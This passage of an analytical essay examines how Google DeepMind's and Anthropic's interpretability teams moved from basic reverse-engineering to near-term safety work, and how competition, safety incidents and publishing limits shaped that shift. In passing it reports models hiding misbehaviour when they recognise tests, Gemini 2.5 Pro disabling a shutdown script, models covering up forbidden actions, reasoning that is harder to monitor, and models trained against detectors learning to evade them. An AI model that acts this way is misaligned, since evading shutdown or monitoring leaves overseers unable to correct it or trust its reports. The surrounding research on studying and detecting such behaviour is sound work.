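Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity. The loss in performance was at most 0.0024 on familiar prompts but 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If those losses are on the same scale as the scores, the probe would rank about one pair in twenty wrongly on unfamiliar prompts, instead of one in a thousand. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information useful for the probe's task.

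The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting this flaw probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

One such test can't settle much, particularly when the simple method scores 0.999 and leaves almost no room for a better one. The team agreed that it would not have changed direction on this result alone. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of data in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and found that simple methods could also detect flaws in datasets. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call the results "substantially more negative" than their earlier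 ones. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

Peng, Movva and colleagues offer the most useful reading of the evidence in *Position*, a 2026 paper. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be poor at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but are especially good at discovering new ones. Nanda had drawn the same distinction in his talk. The DeepMind team had already cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, while keeping them for exploration.

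### What the team decided to do instead

Google DeepMind set out the strategy in full on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It recommends that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of AGI, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. It then recommends finding a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in today's models, and trying the simplest methods on it first.

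Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction in the model's internal activity from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it to make the model less aware of being tested. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The 8% figure would be misleading if the subtracted direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, but the Google team considers this unlikely.

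In the team's own example, the researchers investigated a model's behaviour without needing access to its internals. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied.

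Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind give several reasons for the change. Models had begun to deceive people and recognise tests, so researchers could now study problems that had been hypothetical. Full reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and the autoencoders' errors showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret.

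Newer models also reason in writing before they answer, which makes them much harder to interpret. In a companion post, Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about 50 layers can do about 100 sequential steps of computation for each token (a word or part of one) it produces, or about 100,000 steps over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The usual interpretability tools study the computation for only one token at a time.

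Nanda says the new work is not applied interpretability, because the proxy tasks check a project's findings and are not its purpose. But by the OECD's definitions, finding a way to stop models from recognising tests is applied rather than basic research. Most of the new work is meant for future models, so it is not near-term safety work in the narrow sense. The team did do some near-term work when it looked for strange behaviour in the records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, and the safety report on that model briefly discussed the findings.

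The team also kept some basic research. Its companion post lists the "basic science" of AI psychology and of models that reason in writing. In one project that team members supervised, and on which no release depended, researchers compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it had come from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. When the researchers had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back, they recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This suggests that training had mostly taught the model when to use abilities it already had.

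But the team now tries to learn within two weeks whether an idea is working, and recommends dropping exploratory projects if their findings can't be tested objectively. This rule could end good projects. The same statement describes work supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. Finding an answer took a month or two of exploration, and might not have happened if the researchers had set a measurable task at the start. The Google team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it can reasonably explore for longer.

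### Objections from defenders of the ambitious aim

At a workshop that same month, Bau answered the statement with a story about glassmakers in Murano, near Venice (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In 1600 they were making spectacles, which were extremely useful. Nine years later Galileo ground Murano glass into better telescope lenses and pointed them at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see. He found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is.

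Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and wants part of the field to keep doing it. But the team thinks researchers probably do too much of it already because they enjoy it, though it admits that it can't easily tell how many are attempting full reverse-engineering. Galileo's example doesn't settle the question, since he depended on lenses that a practical trade had learned to make.

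A commenter on the statement, Richard, objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had only considered plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that nearly all progress comes in smaller steps, which can greatly reduce the risk from AI without a theory of intelligence. Richard agreed that they might, but thought this would take luck, and that unprincipled work could also do harm. They disagree mainly about whether people can make advanced AI safe without understanding it deeply. If that understanding is necessary, the team's new strategy gives up the only research that would be enough to make advanced AI safe.

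The most technical defence is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team. It argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future systems if researchers know why it works, and that deep understanding can distinguish between different explanations for the same outward behaviour, such as whether or not a model is scheming. It also disputes the claim that progress has stalled. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, a total of over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's sparse models, described earlier, need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of similar complexity. The comparison favours the new method because OpenAI trained those models to be easy to understand, while the earlier circuit came from an ordinary model.

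A commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because no person could hold all the detail in an AI system. Ambitious researchers can settle for a good but incomplete explanation, but that is close to what pragmatic researchers want. The commenter still thought most of the ambitious projects were worth funding, partly because they are more likely to apply to very different future systems. So the dispute is largely about how many people should do the ambitious work.

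Another reader of the essay raised a harder objection, that a model trained against a simple detector may learn to hide what it detects. A deeper understanding might reveal the cause of the bad behaviour, which developers could then correct directly. The Google team concedes that enough training pressure will defeat any method that intervenes in a model's internals, and is most hopeful about gentle nudges from one solution towards another.

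*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, argues that if researchers have to beat simple methods on measurable tasks, work that scores well will crowd out other work, even if it explains nothing. The team had partly answered this objection in advance by pointing out that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one such test, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. But a theory that takes five years to produce its first testable prediction would still fail a two-week check.

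### The team's work in 2026

The list of posts by Engels, who co-wrote the study of simple methods, suggests that the team kept to its new strategy. By 2026 the team had published the fourth in its series of informal updates. Other work that year looked for ways to describe how a model behaves in training, in tests and in actual use, and to find what causes a particular behaviour. All of this could help with current models.

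Nanda's papers for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, are more mixed. Those listed by ML Anthology include one on getting models to act as they would in real use even when they recognise that they are being tested. Others address general questions, such as how to study a model's written reasoning when it would reason differently on each attempt, and how models plan ahead when writing rhymes.

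These papers are weak evidence about Google's priorities. Researchers submitted them in the autumn of 2025, before the team announced its strategy. Nanda also supervises people in MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, so a paper with his name on it may have taken little of Google's staff time. Work on sparse autoencoders had not stopped entirely either. Three weeks after the team's announcement, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its earlier public collection of sparse autoencoders.

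The mix of the team's work therefore moved from basic towards applied research, with some near-term safety work. Neither the statement nor the later posts include staff numbers, so the team's total effort and its share of Google's resources are unknown.

### Was competition the cause?

The team's explanation fits the order of events. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, when it published the disappointing test results. By July, when Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had stopped hoping to fully reverse-engineer models. Researchers outside AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, had already argued for a similar approach, and they didn't have Google's commercial reasons for favoring it.

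In the statement, Nanda and his colleagues also address the suspicion that the team needed to prove itself useful to Google. They say that they have a lot of autonomy and think this is the best approach. Employees would be unlikely to say anything else in public, so their denial is weak evidence. Their choice of problems is better evidence that they were not under such pressure. Finding out whether a future model is scheming or merely confused would do little for sales of Gemini, and a team under pressure from product managers would probably have promised something more immediate.

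Google's market position is less useful for judging whether a crisis prompted the change. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025. The team therefore announced its change when Google was briefly ahead. But the change took most of the year, and Google had spent much of that time trying to beat OpenAI's chatbot.

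Competition could have affected the team indirectly, through its forecasts. Nanda and his colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, and they particularly value work that would be useful by then. Racing between companies is one reason to expect AGI so soon. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within five years, with the same risk each year, a five-year project has a 50% chance of finishing too late, compared with 13% for a one-year project. The race also produced the more capable models that gave the team its new problems.

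The team says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. Its disappointing results are enough to explain the change without competition, although forecasts that AGI would arrive soon may have made the team more willing to drop slow work. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later, but it faced the same technical problems and the same competition, so its change doesn't help separate the two explanations. Either way, the researchers left full reverse-engineering because they doubted its value, whereas the physicists who joined OSRD left their basic research for something more urgent.

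### The merger and the limits on publishing

Competition is a more likely cause of two changes that affected all of Google's AI research. In late 2022 Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, which it feared would hurt its search business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014, with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Mora describes the result as a single division in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google's treatment of a rival's product as an emergency a few months before the merger is stronger evidence of competition's influence than the timing alone. A merged laboratory can share processors and staff more easily and direct more of them to the next Gemini model. It is unknown whether the merger took resources from alignment research.

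Google reorganised again in August 2026, after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic and repeatedly missing release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Demis Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, while Google said the laboratory would keep its own leadership and its freedom to choose research. One of the engineers said that Google usually responds to a serious failure by reorganising and reallocating computing power. That could put slow research at risk, but Nolan reports no cut to alignment work. She describes only one safety researcher's departure, that of Alex Turner, who resigned in June over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

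The limits on publishing are more directly about rivals. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to release research. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Mora says that the rules included a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, to stop competitors such as OpenAI from using the results. Arora and colleagues found that manufacturers responded to spillovers in the same way, and at DeepMind too, less publishing does not necessarily mean less research.

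The interpretability team seems to have had little trouble publishing. It released its negative results about a week before the Financial Times story, and its full strategy that December. These findings would do little to help a rival build a better chatbot, and the team wanted other researchers to act on them. Safety research on the weaknesses of particular models may be more likely to be held back. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats researchers' claims that the company held back work that made Google's models look bad or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If those weaknesses included safety flaws, the delay would leave OpenAI's users exposed to them for longer, even though Google had already paid for the research.

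## Anthropic's interpretability team and its safety commitments

A year after Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has put more effort into research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

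Most of Lindsey's reasons concern how AI models behave, not sales or rival products. Unlike a purely commercial race, Anthropic's case therefore raises the possibility that an emergency in AI safety could itself push basic safety research aside.

### Why the team changed its priorities

One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have done things that someone must now investigate. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation influenced it. They may not be able to learn this from logs of its actions, but they might from its internal activity. The team has put a lot of effort into such investigations and into explaining the results to the public.

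Another reason is that the models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts has been one of the easiest ways to do this. But a model that can solve more of a problem internally needs to write down fewer steps. If it does three of a task's five steps internally, a reader sees only the other two.

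Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding means that the models are hiding anything, but developers need another way to check the steps the models no longer write down.

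The remaining reason, which Google's team also gave, is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. If slow progress were the whole explanation, the team could have moved to more promising basic research. It did so to some extent, starting new work on model cognition at different levels of abstraction and on generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. The incidents and the less informative reasoning better explain why the team also took on so much near-term safety work.

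Other basic work has continued at Anthropic. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the team's Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The lens averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some of these measurements are very noisy. If nine positions give a value of 2 and one gives 30, the average is 4.8, even though the typical value is 2. The new version groups similar internal states, measures each group separately, and learns to ignore most of the groups that give poor readings.

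No release depended on this improvement, although a better lens would help with audits. Ayonrinde led the project through a fellowship programme, so it may have taken little time from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's alignment researchers have also published a general theory of why AI assistants behave like people. That theory appears on Anthropic's *Alignment* page beside two reports on specific unwanted actions by Claude.

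### From internal activity to readable text

The team's newer tools show how it can make progress without a complete explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a short description in English. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list closer to the original, by reducing:

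error = sum of (original number − rebuilt number)²

In an invented example, the original activity is (3, 4). If the second copy rebuilds it as (2.8, 4.1) from the description "a question about French cooking", the error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If it produces (0, 1) from "a question about sport", the error is 9 + 9 = 18, so training favours the description about cooking.

This method produces sentences, while a sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of features to interpret. But the sentences describe the model's state at one point and don't explain how the network computed it, so the method addresses an easier problem than full reverse-engineering.

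The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the two copies could, in principle, develop a private code or include a false detail that hardly affects the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and their measurements suggest that the descriptions became more informative as training continued. In tests, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

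Anthropic also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Developing the tool was applied research, while examining Opus 4.6 was near-term safety work.

By December, Anthropic was monitoring its models in actual use with systems built on tools that translate activity into text. These monitors look for signs of misbehaviour that the model has not put into words. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

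### An emergency in safety itself

In a commercial race, safety work is directly useful only when a release depends on it. The pressing problem Lindsey describes at Anthropic is more like a pandemic, because the danger itself determines which work is useful.

| | Pandemic | Commercial race | AI safety emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing problem | A disease | A rival's better product | Models that developers can't reliably control |
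| Directly relevant work | Vaccines, tests, treatments | Capabilities research and product development | Monitoring, investigations and fixes |
| Indirectly relevant work | Biology, chemistry and computing | Research behind later products | Basic alignment research |
| Expected effect on safety's share of resources | Not applicable | A fall, except where releases need safety work | A rise |

The last row helps distinguish the two kinds of pressure. If rivals' products are the main problem, safety as a whole should lose share to capabilities research. If unsafe models are the main problem, near-term safety work should gain share, and basic alignment research could become a smaller part of a growing safety effort. Lindsey's update describes a shift in one team's work, which is consistent with a safety emergency but does not establish that safety's share of the company's work has risen.

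The comparison also shares the weakness of the patent study, which could not show that the supporting fields had lost anything. Anthropic's case is better evidence that near-term work replaced basic work, because the change happened within one team, and people can't spend the same hours on investigating an incident and on developing a complete theory of networks. The team could have hired enough people to keep the old programme at its former size, but Lindsey writes that its focus changed, partly because of disappointment with the old programme, which hiring would not have removed.

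The AI emergency is also likely to last longer than the pandemic because AI companies build the models that cause the incidents, whereas vaccine companies did not create the virus. Each more capable model can bring new failures to investigate and may write down less of its reasoning. Filings for Covid-19 tests fell after the emergency passed, but demand for near-term safety work should remain high as long as companies keep training stronger models with methods they don't fully understand.

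### When safety delays a release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) suggests that safety now limits releases in practice. Many employees no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said that both companies had struggled to make these models safe enough, and that the models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Staff have discussed keeping future models inside the companies or not training new ones at all.

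The companies' replies partly support this account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. That delay did happen, and it was for safety, but security work protects the model from theft or misuse and is not alignment research. The rest of the report relies on anonymous sources, and employees' fears are not the same as management decisions. But given the number of sources, this is unlikely to be the opinion of only a few discontented people.

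A company in this position has a strong commercial reason to fund near-term safety work. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $890 million a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, solving a safety problem that is delaying its release would be worth about $89 million for each week saved. A basic research project that might shorten delays in 2031 is much harder to justify on the same grounds.

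This reasoning assumes that researchers already know enough to solve the problem. Mills writes that researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, and that insiders disagree about whether they can. If a solution requires understanding that nobody has yet, it depends on basic alignment research, and a company that wants to release its model should fund that research. OSRD funded basic research for a similar reason during the war, when it paid physicists to measure the constants needed for an atomic bomb. So a safety emergency favours near-term work mainly while managers believe that better monitoring and more fixes will be enough.

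Keeping the strongest models internal would change what safety staff work on but would not reduce their workload much. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company also has to control how it uses the model itself. A model that writes code or designs experiments inside the company would still need monitoring. Its developers would have no public launch deadline, but they would still have to keep pace with any rival that was also using its best model to build the next one.

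### How rivals shorten the time available

Models would probably write down less of their reasoning as they improved even if only one company built them. But that company could keep selling its current model for two years while its researchers studied the next one. A company with close competitors would lose customers if it waited that long. Competition can therefore affect which research gets done by leaving less time to solve this safety problem, even if it didn't cause the problem.

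People at Anthropic have made a similar argument. In September 2026 its alignment lead wrote, quoting an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Amodei's essay calls for pacing, in which companies would coordinate to slow the development of the most capable AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. If each company could slow down alone without much disadvantage, neither would have much need for an agreement.

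Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if companies coordinated on pacing. It thereby acknowledges that its choices depend partly on what other companies do, which counts of papers or staff could not establish. The figures would be most useful for studying basic alignment research if they separated it from near-term safety work.

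In the critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, after which it would pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Anthropic's interpretability team has set its own range for medium-term projects at six to 18 months.

The plan would make more sense if AI did most of the research. If AI systems worked twelve times as fast as people, they could do a year's work in a month. But some experiments require training large models, and designing the experiments faster would not speed up the training. The company would also be relying on AI systems without knowing whether it could trust them. Basic research done beforehand could help people judge whether the AI's alignment results were correct, so a short lead is also a reason to do that research early.

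CA23 infers this strategy from Anthropic's behaviour, and Anthropic has not announced it. The essay also gives arguments for the strategy, including that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. If it has, some of the benefit of Anthropic's safety work goes to its rivals' users, as with other research spillovers.

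### The revised scaling policy

The effect of rivals is most explicit in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling more dangerous models. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would not train models beyond certain levels of danger until it had safeguards to match, even if that meant pausing. Version 3.0, from February 2026, distinguished between measures Anthropic would take whatever others did and measures it thought the whole industry needed. It also dropped the general promise that Anthropic would pause on its own.

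One reason Anthropic gave in its revised policy is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is plausible, particularly for research that needs the newest models. It is also convenient for Anthropic because it allows the company to keep competing, and every other developer could use it the same way.

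The revision also introduced regular risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals for safety and security. Anthropic describes these as public goals on which it will grade its progress, not as hard commitments. One of them is to use interpretability findings when assessing Claude's behaviour. This goal gives the interpretability team a reason to produce tools that work on the next model, but it does not protect general research on how networks work, unlike OpenAI's promise of computing power, which was at least supposed to protect Superalignment.

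The old policy did not protect basic research either, because it required safeguards for particular levels of danger. But if those safeguards weren't ready, a credible threat to pause could have given slow research more time. Without that threat, the time available depends more on what competitors do, and managers have more reason to prefer safety projects that will finish before the next model arrives.

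### What the stock-market filing adds

Anthropic had to disclose its finances and risks to investors before it sold shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows that the company does not face the kind of money shortage that indebted companies faced in 2008.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163bn | $16.286bn |
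| Compute and infrastructure expense | $2.334bn | $8.945bn |
| That expense per dollar of revenue | $2.01 | $0.55 |

The revenue and expense figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The expense presumably includes the cost of running Claude for paying customers, so it could have nearly quadrupled without any increase in the computing power available for alignment research. The figures show that Claude has become much cheaper to provide relative to the revenue it brings in, but not how much Anthropic spends on basic research.

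Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. Spreading this evenly over five years would cost $160 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic therefore needs much more revenue or outside capital to pay this, although it told investors to expect slower growth.

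Those commitments to buy computing power could eventually act like the debts that came due in 2008. Anthropic couldn't easily cancel them, so if sales disappointed, managers would look for savings elsewhere, and research with no immediate product would be an obvious place to cut. For now, the commitments give Anthropic a reason to improve the products that bring in revenue, and a large supply of processors, some of which its alignment researchers could use.

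*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the risks stated in the company's filing. By this account, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic supports having outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

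Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about everything that might go wrong, and 94 of the filing's 335 pages are about risks. Its warning about rivals is therefore weaker evidence of what managers think than an internal memo would be. Still, both the warning and the revised scaling policy, which Anthropic wrote for a different audience, cite rivals as a reason not to slow down alone.

### Innovation after a company goes public

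Selling shares may also add pressure. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the finance economist Shai Bernstein studied American companies that filed for a stock-market listing between 1985 and 2003. He compared about 1,500 that completed their listings with about 300 that withdrew and stayed private. Comparing listed companies with private ones in general would be misleading, because companies often list just after finishing their best inventions, when they would have slowed down anyway.

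Companies might also withdraw because their prospects had worsened, so he used movements in the NASDAQ index over the two months after each filing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw, whatever the quality of its research. Two similar companies that filed a few months apart could therefore have different outcomes, one listing and the other withdrawing, mainly by luck. The method assumes that those two months of share prices affect later innovation only by changing whether the company lists.

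Bernstein found that in the five years after filing to go public, the patents of companies that went public received about 40% fewer citations each than they otherwise would have. The number of patents did not detectably change. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found a similar contrast after the cuts of 2008, when citations fell much more than patents. In Bernstein's study, inventors also became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. But the listed companies hired new inventors and bought other companies' technology, so they changed how they obtained inventions.

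Anthropic's unusual ownership might reduce this effect. Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers protect ambitious research better when shareholders can't easily remove them. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. The company must also balance profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. These arrangements protect the founders' discretion, so they help basic alignment research only if the founders decide to fund it.

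The listing can't have caused much of the change in the interpretability team, which happened over the year before Lindsey's update. Anthropic submitted its first draft filing privately on 1 June and went public only in the autumn. Any effect like the one Bernstein found would appear over the next few years, perhaps first through departures, as researchers become able to sell their shares. Those who leave could continue basic alignment research at a university or non-profit, and some would be rich enough to pay for it themselves.

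## Safety papers and staff counted across AI companies

The histories of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rely largely on memos, resignations and the companies' own explanations. The closest equivalent to the pandemic patent data is a count of research papers across the industry. Papers record basic research better than patents do, but companies choose which papers to release, and counts rarely separate basic from near-term work.

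### Five companies and six universities

The largest count comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment" and "robustness", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

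The language model put each paper into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents
- policy and governance
- risks after release

For most comparisons, Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

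The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and their output in both accelerated. Most of the testing research studied models before release, while about 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with products in use. Across all the companies' papers, 4% covered subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine or finance.

The companies' alignment research grew during the race that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, about halfway through the period. This counts against a simple prediction that competition makes safety research decline. Safety also made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% at the universities, which were under much less commercial pressure. The comparison with universities is weaker evidence, because the companies' share might have been even higher without the race.

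The figures are compatible with a shift from basic to near-term work. Testing a model before its release is near-term safety work, and the alignment category combines routine improvements to commercial assistants with general research on deception. Strauss and colleagues instead criticize companies for studying models in the laboratory too much and products in use too little. They blame commercial incentives and a belief that the main danger comes from the model itself. The risk of lawsuits is another possible reason, since a company has little to gain from publishing evidence that its product harmed someone.

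Strauss and colleagues also found that all public research on generative AI, not only safety research, fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that Google was withholding papers from competitors and had turned DeepMind from a research laboratory into the developer of a product, Gemini. However, papers also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbots to protect from competitors. Some of the decline may therefore be due to papers missing from the database, for example if it was slow to add recent ones.

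### From the 2024 survey to the 2026 index

An earlier survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used narrower categories. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney and two colleagues found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
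|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 | 1% |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | 0% |
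| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Even with these categories, it is unclear how much of the work was basic. The basic share is 26% (21 of 80 papers) if only interpretability and safety by design count, and 74% (59 papers) if everything counts except robustness, evaluations and removing dangerous abilities. Most of the difference comes from the human feedback category, which includes both the training of today's chatbots and methods, such as debate, that researchers intend for much stronger systems.

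Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies could gain from studying each subject, such as a better reputation, compliance with regulations or a more useful product. They expected little increase in companies' incentives to study safety by design, interactions among several AI systems, or deliberately misaligned models.

The best update is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades nine AI companies. The index counts papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, and excludes capabilities research.

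| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, published none.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together published 22 safety papers in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. At the rate of the first five months, they would publish 48 in 2026. Their total therefore rose during the race, but the increase in 2025 came entirely from Anthropic, while the combined count for the other two fell from 23 to 18. With numbers this small, a few late papers could account for that fall. The method also changed slightly after July 2025, when the Institute's staff began extending the list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled.

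Growth in the whole field gives a rough idea of how safety's share of the companies' work changed. According to counts in *Whose Safety?* (2026), three leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) accepted 6,619 papers in 2023 and 12,319 in 2025, an increase of 86%. The three companies' safety papers increased by 73%, so they roughly kept up with the field. A better comparison would be with everything the companies do, which has probably grown much faster than conference papers.

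The table also shows how poorly papers track decisions. OpenAI's highest count is for 2024, the year it closed Superalignment.

### Research that companies keep to themselves

Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that publishing a technique could help rivals build more capable systems or help attackers get around a safeguard. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper. Interpretability is fairly safe to publish, but some work on resisting attacks is not, so published papers probably overstate interpretability's share of companies' safety research.

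In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's main safety team reports that most of its oversight group is experimenting with forms of debate and has not yet published any of this work (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Most of the team's work on safeguards is also unpublished. The company's research on severe risks has spread from this team to many others across Google, which makes it harder to count by looking for known safety researchers.

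Google DeepMind has also published fewer safety papers as its safety staff has grown. Its AGI safety teams had between 30 and 50 people in 2024, depending on who is counted. They almost doubled in size, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024. Over the same two years, the company's papers in the Institute's count fell from 13 to 11. New staff need time to produce papers, but the count for 2025 was lower again.

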